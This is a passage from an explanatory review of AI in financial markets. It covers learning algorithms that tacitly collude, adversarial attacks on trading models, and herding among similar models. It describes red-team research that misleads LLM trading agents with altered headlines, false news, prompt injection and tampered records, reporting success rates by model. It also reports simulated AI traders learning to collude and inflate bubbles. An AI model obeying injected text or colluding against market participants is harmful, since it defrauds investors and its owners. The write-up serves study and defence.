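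The planning programs overcame both obstacles in simulation. They learned what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from deflating them. According to Goldstein, the programs typically exaggerated a genuine rise in value, and reactive Q-learners did not behave this way. This behaviour would be worse for the market than cautious trading because it makes prices swing more as well as adjust less accurately. The result depends on a planning module and on trend followers who keep buying despite their losses, though real trend followers might withdraw.

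### Market makers and language models

Market makers can collude by keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. Rama Cont and Wei Xiong simulated competing market makers using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. The simulated market makers learned to set gaps strictly above the competitive level, according to the summary in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024).

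Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied simpler Q-learning market makers that faced better-informed customers. These programs also charged more than the competitive price, though the excess shrank as more of them competed. According to Dou and colleagues, the programs kept no memory of earlier states, so they couldn't have been punishing each other for past price cuts. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) cites a mathematical proof that one type of Q-learner without memory converges to bid-ask spreads above the competitive level. High trading costs can therefore result from how programs learn, without any threat of punishment.

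Whether algorithms learn to collude also depends on the game researchers set up. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) found that Q-learning market makers cooperate without communication when the payoffs resemble a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the other cooperates too. Cooperation is easier to achieve there than in the speculators' game, where an agent can always gain in the short run by not cooperating. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), by contrast, one agent took business from another and narrowed the average gap between buying and selling prices. But that game was zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain was the other's loss, so the agents had nothing to gain from cooperating.

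Evidence on LLM trading agents is limited. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. An LLM doesn't need millions of rounds to arrive at this strategy, since its training data includes text about price wars and cartels. It is not yet known whether LLM agents would do the same in a noisy financial market, but in the fund experiments by Anand and colleagues they coordinated less well than Q-learners.

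### Objections and replies

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion". Dou and colleagues say openly that they define collusion by behaviour, while legal definitions usually emphasise intent. Over-pruning fits the word least well, because economists often require both high prices and a scheme to punish anyone who undercuts them, and over-pruning involves no punishment.

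The claim in Brown's title is harder to accept. The competitive benchmark already accounts for the way informed traders in ordinary markets hold back to avoid moving the price against themselves. In the example, the speculators buy 4,000 shares each, although they could keep buying until the price reached $10.12. Δ measures only the additional caution that each speculator would abandon if it correctly maximised its own profit in the current round.

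Another objection is that the programs learn too slowly for real markets. The simulations took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that is between three years and about 8,500 years, and no market stays the same for that long. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such programs in simulators before using them, and their own experiments took at most six hours each on 400 processor cores. This answer is only partly convincing, because their programs learned together, whereas real firms would train theirs separately and against different simulated rivals. Two programs trained that way might have incompatible thresholds for punishment. Over-pruning should survive separate training better, because each program can acquire the bias on its own.

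Q-learning is also a very simple method. Cont and Xiong show that dealers using more advanced programs can reach similar outcomes, and Dou and colleagues found that giving their programs more information strengthened collusion through price triggers. But over-pruning costs the firm money. In the example, a program that buys 3,000 shares against a cautious rival gives up an average of $20 per round. A competent developer could notice this, because after each round the firm can estimate what a larger order would have earned and correct the abandoned entry. Dou and colleagues note that such methods need an accurate model of the market, and few firms have one. Still, each firm has a reason to fix the bias, even though they would all earn less if they all did. No firm has the same reason to remove a price trigger, because deviating is unprofitable when a rival punishes it.

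Competition from outside could undo collusion too. Suppose a third speculator, who also knows that the share is worth $10.12, joins two colluders who buy 3,000 shares each. The newcomer's best order is 3,000 shares, which raises the price to $10.09, the same price as if all three competed. Each of the original two now earns $90 instead of $180. But the newcomer needs the same information, which is presumably expensive, or more traders would already have it. A newcomer that learns by the same method may also become just as cautious. Dou and colleagues varied the learning rates between speculators, and they report that collusion persists when the market maker is also a Q-learner. But the speculators in all of these tests were Q-learners, so the tests provide little evidence about a market where one firm uses deep reinforcement learning, another a decision tree and a third a human trader.

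Some researchers doubt that the punishment keeps profits high. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* describes an analysis in which high prices and apparent retaliation both arise because programs explore at the same time and relearn slowly, and neither causes the other. In the speculators' market, Δ fell when programs could no longer see the previous price, which is evidence against this explanation, though the reservation about table size still applies.

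Nobody has yet shown a real case of trading programs learning to collude, but simulations in other industries suggest that programs can. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found signs of tacit collusion among programs that bid to supply power, especially where the network was congested, though it describes the results as an alarm bell and not as conclusive. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose in two-station markets when both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They had to infer adoption from how the prices behaved.

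Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that collusion is absent. He also argues that simulations of AI are fairly credible guides to real markets, because awareness of being in an experiment can affect human volunteers but not programs. But even if a program behaves identically in a simulation and a real market, the simulated market can still have the wrong amount of noise, the wrong rivals, or speculators with far too precise information about an asset's value.

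### Why competition law struggles

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. US courts have generally held that firms may watch and adapt to each other's prices, as long as they do not agree to do so. Investigators therefore look for communication between firms. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz found that market makers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. The quoting pattern raised suspicion of collusion, but the Justice Department also had recordings of traders pressing each other to keep the gap wide.

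Learning programs would leave no such recordings. With price triggers, an investigator could read a program's table and show that it trades aggressively after a large price response. This behavior would work like a threat, but each program would only be reacting to a public price, and the firms might never have been in contact. Over-pruning leaves even less evidence, because the table would show only low values for large orders, and a risk-averse firm's table might look the same.

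The legal test could be based on outcomes instead, and Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. But to show that two firms bought too little, a regulator would need to know how much competing firms would have bought. That depends on λ, the number of informed traders and what each of them knew about the share's value. Dou and colleagues can calculate this benchmark because they set those conditions themselves when they built their market.

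Rules about program design avoid that problem but can backfire. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory or complexity might prevent price triggers but worsen over-pruning, because a cruder learner is more likely to abandon a good strategy after a few bad rounds.

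## How false or altered information misleads trading models

In Byrd's spoofing simulation, the ten order-book programs lost money because their input included another trader's misleading orders. Most trading models have a similar weakness because anyone can influence their input by placing an order, publishing an article or posting on social media. Someone who expects a model to react can bet on the reaction in advance. For example, the people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, a US company that owns farmland, bet on a fall in its share price before they published the report (CU Boulder, 2025). An outsider can do this without access to an investor's model or data, as the researcher Dakuo Wang points out in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*.

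Outsiders can mislead a model in three ways. They can publish a false report that the model treats as true. They can make small changes to numerical inputs, such as the number of shares on offer, that switch a forecast from "buy" to "sell". They can also write text that a language model treats as an instruction from its owner, which researchers call prompt injection.

### The false tweet of April 2013

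On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the US news agency Associated Press (AP) and posted that two explosions had hit the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in market value, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. That was a fall of about 1%. AP and the White House denied the report, and prices returned to roughly their earlier level within a few more minutes.

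The recovery did not help anyone who had sold near the bottom. A program that sold a $1 million portfolio after the 1% fall and bought it back after the recovery would have lost about $10,000.

The event shows that one false post can move a large market. It is weaker evidence that false posts mislead trading programs, because people read the post too, and Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers took part.

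### Orders that change a forecast

Research on altered numerical inputs predates LLM trading agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network on Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from autumn 2019. Each model received 60 seconds of data, sampled every hundredth of a second, and predicted whether a price measure would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. They were test cases, much simpler than the models trading firms use.

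The price measure was an average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares in the orders at each price. If the order book holds only an order to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 and an order to sell 1,000 at $10.01, the average is $10.00. A trader who adds an order to buy 2,000 shares at $9.98 lowers the average to $9.99, even though no shares have been traded.

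A model trained on noisy data might seem safe from such small changes. But random noise mostly cancels out, and deliberate changes don't. In a linear model with 6,000 inputs, the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₆₀₀₀δ₆₀₀₀

where each w is a weight and each δ is the change in that input. If all the weights are the same size and every input moves by the same small amount in a random direction, the sum is typically about 77 times a single term (the square root of 6,000). If someone picks each direction to match the sign of the weight, the sum is 6,000 times a single term. A real attacker has less freedom than this, because an order stays in the book for a while and shifts many successive inputs together.

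Goldblum and colleagues used a computer to search for orders that would cause trading models to make wrong predictions. The attacker could change only the quantities at existing prices and could not know the future, so the patterns had to work across many market conditions. The models were vulnerable, and some of the patterns matched spoofing strategies that human traders already used.

The study separates the cost of an attack from the capital it requires. In the example above, the trader needs $19,960 to place the order. If the trader cancels the order before anyone fills it, the cost is zero. If someone fills it and each share is worth $9.96 at the end of the minute, the cost is $40. An attack can therefore be cheap for someone with plenty of capital who can accept the risk of owning the shares. These calculations leave out trading fees. The simulation also replays historical data, so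 other traders never respond to the false orders.

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) studied an attacker who alters data on its way to the trading program. It tested one small, reusable change against three forecasting models, including cases where the attacker could not inspect the model. It concluded that the risk was much higher than expected. The attacker must get into the data feed, however, which is far harder than placing an order.

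### Headlines with hidden content

Small changes can also mislead a model that reads text. The IBM article describes how researchers fooled stock-prediction models by quoting an influential person's tweet with a word or two altered.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered news headlines in ways a human reader would not see, by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and adding hidden clauses. Their trading system combined a neural network's price forecast with a language model's rating of the news, and they tested it with nine different language models. In the worst case, altering the headlines on a single day reduced the annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

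### False news and LLM trading agents

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed October 2025 prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks, without trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when the researchers added false stories. The paper does not name the language model. With genuine news, the agent's annual volatility was 30%, so its monthly return would typically vary by about 9 percentage points. The 6.3-point drop from the genuine-news return could therefore result from a few stock choices.

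A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when given false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as partial protection, but they did not run the same agent with genuine news for comparison. The agent also had only 27% of its money invested on average, so false stories could not have cost it much.

Attacks on an agent's own records were more dangerous, though they require access to the owner's system. When altered records showed that the fixed-sequence agent still held shares, it kept selling, built up a large bet on falling prices and lost 61% of its money. Other altered records showed that the first agent held none of one stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the market went up.

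Returns are a poor measure of whether an attack worked, as the next experiment also shows. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023. Their program subtly altered real news stories, for example by changing a figure or the stated cause of an event, and learned from which changes affected the agent's decisions. They compared the program with three general-purpose methods.

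| Source of false news | Decisions changed | Return over 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.50% |
| LIFE | 15.00% | 39.86% |
| Pliny | 16.67% | 52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 21.67% | 44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 26.67% | 22.27% |

Three of the four attacks increased the agent's return. AutoRedTrader changed 16 of the 60 decisions but barely affected the return. Part of this attack altered the agent's instructions, which an outsider who only posts news cannot do. Without that part, it changed 14 decisions. These counts include every decision that differed from the run with clean news, so the agent's randomness may explain some of the changes.

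Wang and Saxena controlled for this randomness in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. They repeated 150 decisions without false news, and none changed. They then tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on 15 US stocks. False information changed 62% of its decisions, while text written as an instruction changed only 14%. This is probably because the owner's prompt tells the agent to trade on news, so the agent can act on a false report without disobeying the prompt, as it would if it followed a command to ignore it. However, their agent had no tools, and prompt injection could be more dangerous for an agent that can browse the web or move money.

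The agent seemed to respond to how credible a report sounded. In a small test with one false claim, removing either the mention of a source or the urgent wording reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. More capable models resisted some attacks better and others worse. The table shows the share of decisions that changed in a test of five strong attacks on five stocks.

| Model | False factual reports | Fake technical indicators | All five attacks |
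|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4o could check fake indicators against the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to check a false report of an arrest against. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the test marked a false news item as adversarial, but did so 46% of the time when the item looked like an ordinary headline. In their separate review of trading designs, Wang and Saxena found that three newer models also sold whole positions after a fake headline and after old hoaxes.

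Ordinary news may have much less influence. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no change in any measure of risk when agents received another company's headlines. Agents with access to headlines sold 31.4% of the shares they held in companies with bad news, while agents without headlines sold 31.2%, apparently because the price had already fallen. These results are consistent with the other experiments, whose false reports announced dramatic events that prices did not yet reflect, but they suggest that a false story has to be striking to change what an agent does.

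### Agents that look robust because they do not trade

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, tested 12 models on cryptocurrency trading under four conditions: clean prices, random noise, noise with misleading trends, and false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, out of 100, combines return, Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and the largest fall from a peak. These are the results for four of the models:

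| Model | Clean | Noise | Misleading trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |

Seven of the 12 models, including Grok, scored about 33 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models hardly traded or bought and held. An agent that ignores all signals cannot be misled by false ones, and an agent that never trades also avoids any loss from a peak. A ranking based only on the drop in score between clean and altered data would therefore place these models among the most robust.

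Combined scores hide the problem. Grok came second in the whole benchmark because it did well on other tasks, such as finding facts in company filings, and cryptocurrency trading counted for only a quarter of the total. Noise nearly halved Gemma's result, but the model still had the highest combined cryptocurrency score, 51.7, because results on clean data had the largest weight in the formula.

Inactivity is inferred from flat scores rather than a count of trades. Each model also ran only once, on six cryptocurrency tasks. GPT-4o scored six points higher with false signals than with clean data, so gaps of that size may be due to chance.

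A better test would report how often each agent trades and separate the cases where it was about to trade from those where it wasn't. In Wang and Saxena's results, for example, false news changed 28% of their agent's decisions across five stocks under a conservative setting. But the rate was 70% for the two stocks the agent was about to buy and zero for the three it would have left alone anyway.

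### Checking sources

A useful test of a defence against false news has to count the genuine news it blocks as well as the false stories, because a filter that blocked all news would stop every false story. According to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), most systems that use language models to rate news don't account for the quality of the source. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, and none of them both checks where a story came from and compares it with other sources.

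Checking the publisher against an approved list takes almost no time and would stop most posts from unknown accounts. It would not have stopped the 2013 tweet, which came from AP's real account. A stricter rule is to act only on documents the company itself has signed or filed. But US companies generally have four business days to report a major event to the regulator, and by then the price has usually moved. Companies also sometimes lie, and a signature proves only who wrote a statement.

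Waiting for a second source gives better protection if that source is independent. Suppose 5% of an outlet's dramatic reports are false. Within five minutes, a second outlet confirms 80% of the true ones and, if it does its own reporting, repeats only 1% of the false ones. Confirmation then reduces the chance that a report is false from 5% to less than 0.1%. If the second outlet copies the first and repeats 60% of its false reports, the chance falls only to 3.8%. Copying is common because news agencies such as AP supply other outlets with stories. A program therefore has to trace each report to its origin instead of just counting outlets, since several outlets may be repeating the same mistake.

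A program that waited five minutes would have avoided selling on the 2013 tweet. With genuine news, the same delay can cost most of the profit. If the $10 share rises 9 cents of an eventual 12 while the program waits, it can earn at most the remaining 3 cents.

Recent prices are a faster check. When Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of price history, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. This check can also mislead once other traders have reacted to a false story. A program that checked prices two minutes after the AP tweet would have found a falling market, which seemed to confirm the story.

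Wang and Saxena also tested whether several copies of a model could check each other. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then advised the trader, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated among themselves, it was 74%, because the discussion made the false story look like a consensus. All three analysts read the same feed, so the aggregator could not replace an independent source. Each extra model call also adds delay, often of seconds.

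### Limiting what a text can trigger

An owner can let an agent read unverified news but limit how much money the agent can trade on it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false report led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to commit about $16,000. If the price moves 5% against the trade, the loss is $800. A $2,000 cap on trades based on unverified news would reduce the loss to $100. The cap causes no delay, but it limits the profit on genuine news. It has to apply to the total traded on all unverified news, or an attacker could get around it by publishing several stories.

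Other safeguards are specific to language models. Software can remove hidden text and replace lookalike letters almost instantly, which should stop the kind of headline that Rizvani and colleagues used. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to treat headlines as data, not as instructions. This adds no delay, but the model may not always follow the prompt. A stronger design uses one model to read the article and fill in a few fixed fields, such as the company and the type of event, and passes only those fields to the trading model. This adds one model call and makes prompt injection much harder. None of these measures helps against a plainly written false report, because the fields would still contain the false event.

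### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes before anyone uses it. The developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is the original input, y is the correct answer and δ is the change that does the most damage within a set limit. This resembles distributionally robust optimisation, except that the worst case applies to each input separately. The extra work happens during training, which can take several times as long, so it does not slow down trading.

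Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered data. The forecasting models that Goldblum and colleagues tested were only about one to four percentage points better than guessing, so even a small loss of accuracy could erase that advantage. Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of alteration the developer included in training, and attackers can look for others.

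Training a model on the text of news reports offers little protection against false news. A true report of an executive's arrest and a false one can be identical word for word, so the training cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Wang and Saxena make the same argument about any filter that examines only the wording. If a model is trained to ignore the false report, the model will ignore the true one as well.

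## How similar models come to act alike

A false headline that fools one trading agent costs its owner money, but if it fools thousands of agents at once, their orders move the price for everyone. Published agent designs are similar enough to make this plausible. Of the 15 that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news and 12 read company filings. Hobbyists who build agents without writing code mostly use the same few free data feeds.

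Firms can become alike without using language models. Two forecasters that learn from the same price history tend to find the same patterns, and two Q-learners with the same settings are prone to the same over-pruning. Shared risk rules also make firms similar. In the first section's example, the twenty funds that all sold after a 3% fall could have used twenty different forecasting models.

### Counting independent decision makers

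Suppose N traders each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors all have variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two traders is ρ (rho). The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N, so a large crowd is very accurate. Setting the general expression equal to σ²/N_eff gives the number of independent traders who would do equally well:

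N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However large the crowd gets, this effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose 100 funds trade the $10 share, and the mistaken part of each fund's order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. With λ at 0.00001, a net order of that size moves the price by 10 cents. If ρ is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 84,000 shares, which corresponds to a price move of about 84 cents.

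Only shared mistakes do this kind of damage. If all 100 funds correctly see that a share is too cheap, their buying brings the price to fundamental value sooner.

### Shared mistakes across language models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ in small prediction markets, where traders bet on the answer to a question and the price reflects the crowd's estimate. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors (ρ) was 0.696, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone (70.2%). Markets with forty copies also did no better than one copy.

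Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model but only 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but only if each uses a different model. Five copies each of two models are equivalent to about 1.8, because 20 of the 45 pairs share a model.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which developers take pairs of answers and adjust the model to favour the better one. This pushes every copy toward the same answers. In Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so developers are unlikely to drop this stage for the sake of variety.

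These correlations partly reflect how hard the questions are, since any group of forecasters tends to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. The study has no human group for comparison. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about popular misconceptions may also raise the correlations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

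The main sources of similarity between models differ across the two leaderboards. On the larger one, coming from the same company adds about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, sharing a basic architecture adds 8, and both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds 5. On the smaller one, a shared company adds only 2 points, while the same gain in accuracy adds more than 13. A firm that buys models from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects, especially if it chooses the two most accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

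### Language models as traders

Trivia questions are a poor test of how models make trading decisions. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, warned that if most investment firms used generative AI, their systems might all signal "sell" at once. Wang and Saxena describe a test in which eight language models' stock-price predictions rose and fell together. That alone doesn't show a shared mistake, since eight accurate forecasters would also agree. They also cite a test by Apte in which giving trading agents the same prompt concentrated their actions.

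Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to separate useful agreement from the rest. They split each order into a part that pushes the price toward fundamental value and a remainder:

order = b × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

Here b measures how strongly a model responds to mispricing. Seven models each responded to 64 invented market situations that varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' views. The remainders were so correlated that averaging over an unlimited number of such models would cut their variance only from 0.021 to 0.010. By the formula above, this is about the same reduction as averaging over two independent models.

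Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. The pair's average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, together with whether the same company made both models, explained 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs. Sharing a maker had no clear effect on its own.

The trend is less certain than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model. A remainder is not necessarily a mistake, because it includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views.

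Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with noise traders and copies of one language model. Fundamental value started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. The price stayed closer to fundamental value as the share of language-model agents increased. Without noise traders, the average gap between price and fundamental value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders in response to mispricing.

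The result reversed when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up only of language-model agents, the gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction, down from 100% with neutral comments. The share was 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

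This is good evidence that shared false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence for the claim in the title. Although the most capable of the three models was misled most often, three models with three runs per setting are too few to establish a trend. No simulated market contained more than one language model, so the experiments did not test whether similarity between different models causes harm.

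### The quant losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that used similar computer strategies to choose US shares lost large sums within days, while the broad market ended the week slightly higher. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys shares that have just done badly and sells short those that have just done well. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% between Tuesday and Thursday and regained 5.92% on Friday. Trading with borrowed money would have multiplied both the loss and the gain.

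Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. It sold shares that other funds also held and bought back shares that those funds had also bet against. The other funds lost money on both sides, and some of them cut their positions too.

The strategy had become crowded over many years. Khandani and Lo estimate that its average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep their profits up, which left them less able to hold their positions through a loss.

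Most of the strategies used rules written by people, rather than machine learning in the modern sense. The rules ranked shares by recent returns, price relative to earnings and similar measures, and the people who wrote them had drawn on the same research and data. The episode therefore shows that firms can become dangerously similar without sharing a model or knowing that they are similar, but not whether machine learning makes this more likely. The sequence of events is also inferred from simulated returns, since nobody has published the funds' trades.

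### A simulated run on a fund

Investors may also act alike because each fears what the others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested how learning programs and language models behave in that position. Their simulated mutual fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide at the same time whether to redeem, which means taking their money out, or to stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay this, the fund has to use up assets worth 1.25, because it sells them at a discount. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

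(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.76, staying is. Economic theory makes four predictions:

1. If everyone knows θ, all 30 redeem below 0.5 and all stay above 0.76. In between, either outcome is possible.
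2. Adding a risk of default changes nothing if the average return stays the same. In this version, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise.
3. If each investor has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, all of them redeem when their estimate is below the same threshold, here about 0.57.
4. Needless redemptions, meaning those that occur when θ is above 0.5, increase as the fund's assets become harder to sell.

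Anand and colleagues ran the game with 30 Q-learners and then with 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Without default risk, both groups behaved as predicted when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at θ = 0.56. Switching there is the best response to others who choose at random.

The copies of R1 made different choices, although they had identical prompts and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. When θ was 0.55, some copies predicted that the others would stay, and some predicted that they would redeem. Still others treated each choice as equally likely or planned for the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make the copies reason differently.

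Default risk made the Q-learners redeem far too often, even when θ was as high as about 0.85. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so that staying pays 1.6 on average:

1. A Q-learner's entry for staying is 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default multiplies it by 0.9.
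2. Five defaults in a row bring the entry down to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run is only about one in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds.
3. The program now redeems and, as exploration fades, rarely tries staying again.
4. Its exit lowers what the remaining investors earn. If all the others have left, staying still pays 1.05 on average, but a single default pushes an entry of 1.05 below 1.

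A default affects every program that stayed, so they all learn the wrong lesson at the same time. The error resembles the over-pruning that lets trading programs collude, but here it harms the programs themselves. Anand and colleagues call the outcome "lose-lose" in their 2026 summary.

Making defaults less severe reduced the problem. When investors who did not redeem got 0.75 after a default, and the average return was unchanged, the Q-learners stopped redeeming at a θ about 20 points lower. Slower learning only delayed the rush to redeem. When the fund could also run out of cash, which made redeeming risky, the programs kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.95.

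R1 behaved almost the same with and without default risk, because it compared average payoffs. When each copy of R1 had a private estimate of θ, most of the disagreement between copies disappeared, and they all reasoned that everyone would redeem below some threshold. When θ was 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. When the estimates were less accurate, the Q-learners redeemed too often, but no longer all together, because they did not all receive the same information.

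The fourth prediction held for R1. It held less well for Q-learners that faced default risk and had accurate estimates, because they redeemed at almost every θ no matter how hard the assets were to sell.

In an interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik called language models the safer choice for stability and Q-learners the more predictable group. That may overstate how safe language models are in general, since the paper tested only one. R1's reasoning also mentioned "global games", the branch of theory behind the third prediction, so the model may have recognised a textbook problem that would be less clear-cut in real markets. When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of funds and investing from the prompt, fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming.

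### Speed and common data in a crisis

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann use the same branch of theory in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025). According to Anand and colleagues' summary, they argue that AI can make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt because it processes information better, relies on shared data sources and acts faster.

In the redemption game, better information makes investors act more alike. Suppose θ falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If investors' private estimates are off by up to 0.05, the predicted share who redeem rises from about 22% to 72%. If the estimates are off by at most 0.01, it rises from zero to 100%. Investors with more accurate estimates make fewer mistakes on average, but they all switch to redeeming at nearly the same value of θ.

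Shared data can make this worse. If every firm buys its estimate from the same supplier, one wrong figure can start a run on a healthy fund. Those who sell first get the best prices, so each firm has a reason to act before it has checked the news or seen what others do. Fast systems could also calm a market if they detected that a fall was unjustified and bought. The theory explains how a crisis could speed up, but not how often that would happen.

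### When language models herd less than people

The best evidence that language models do not simply follow the crowd comes from the US Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments, using language models in place of people.

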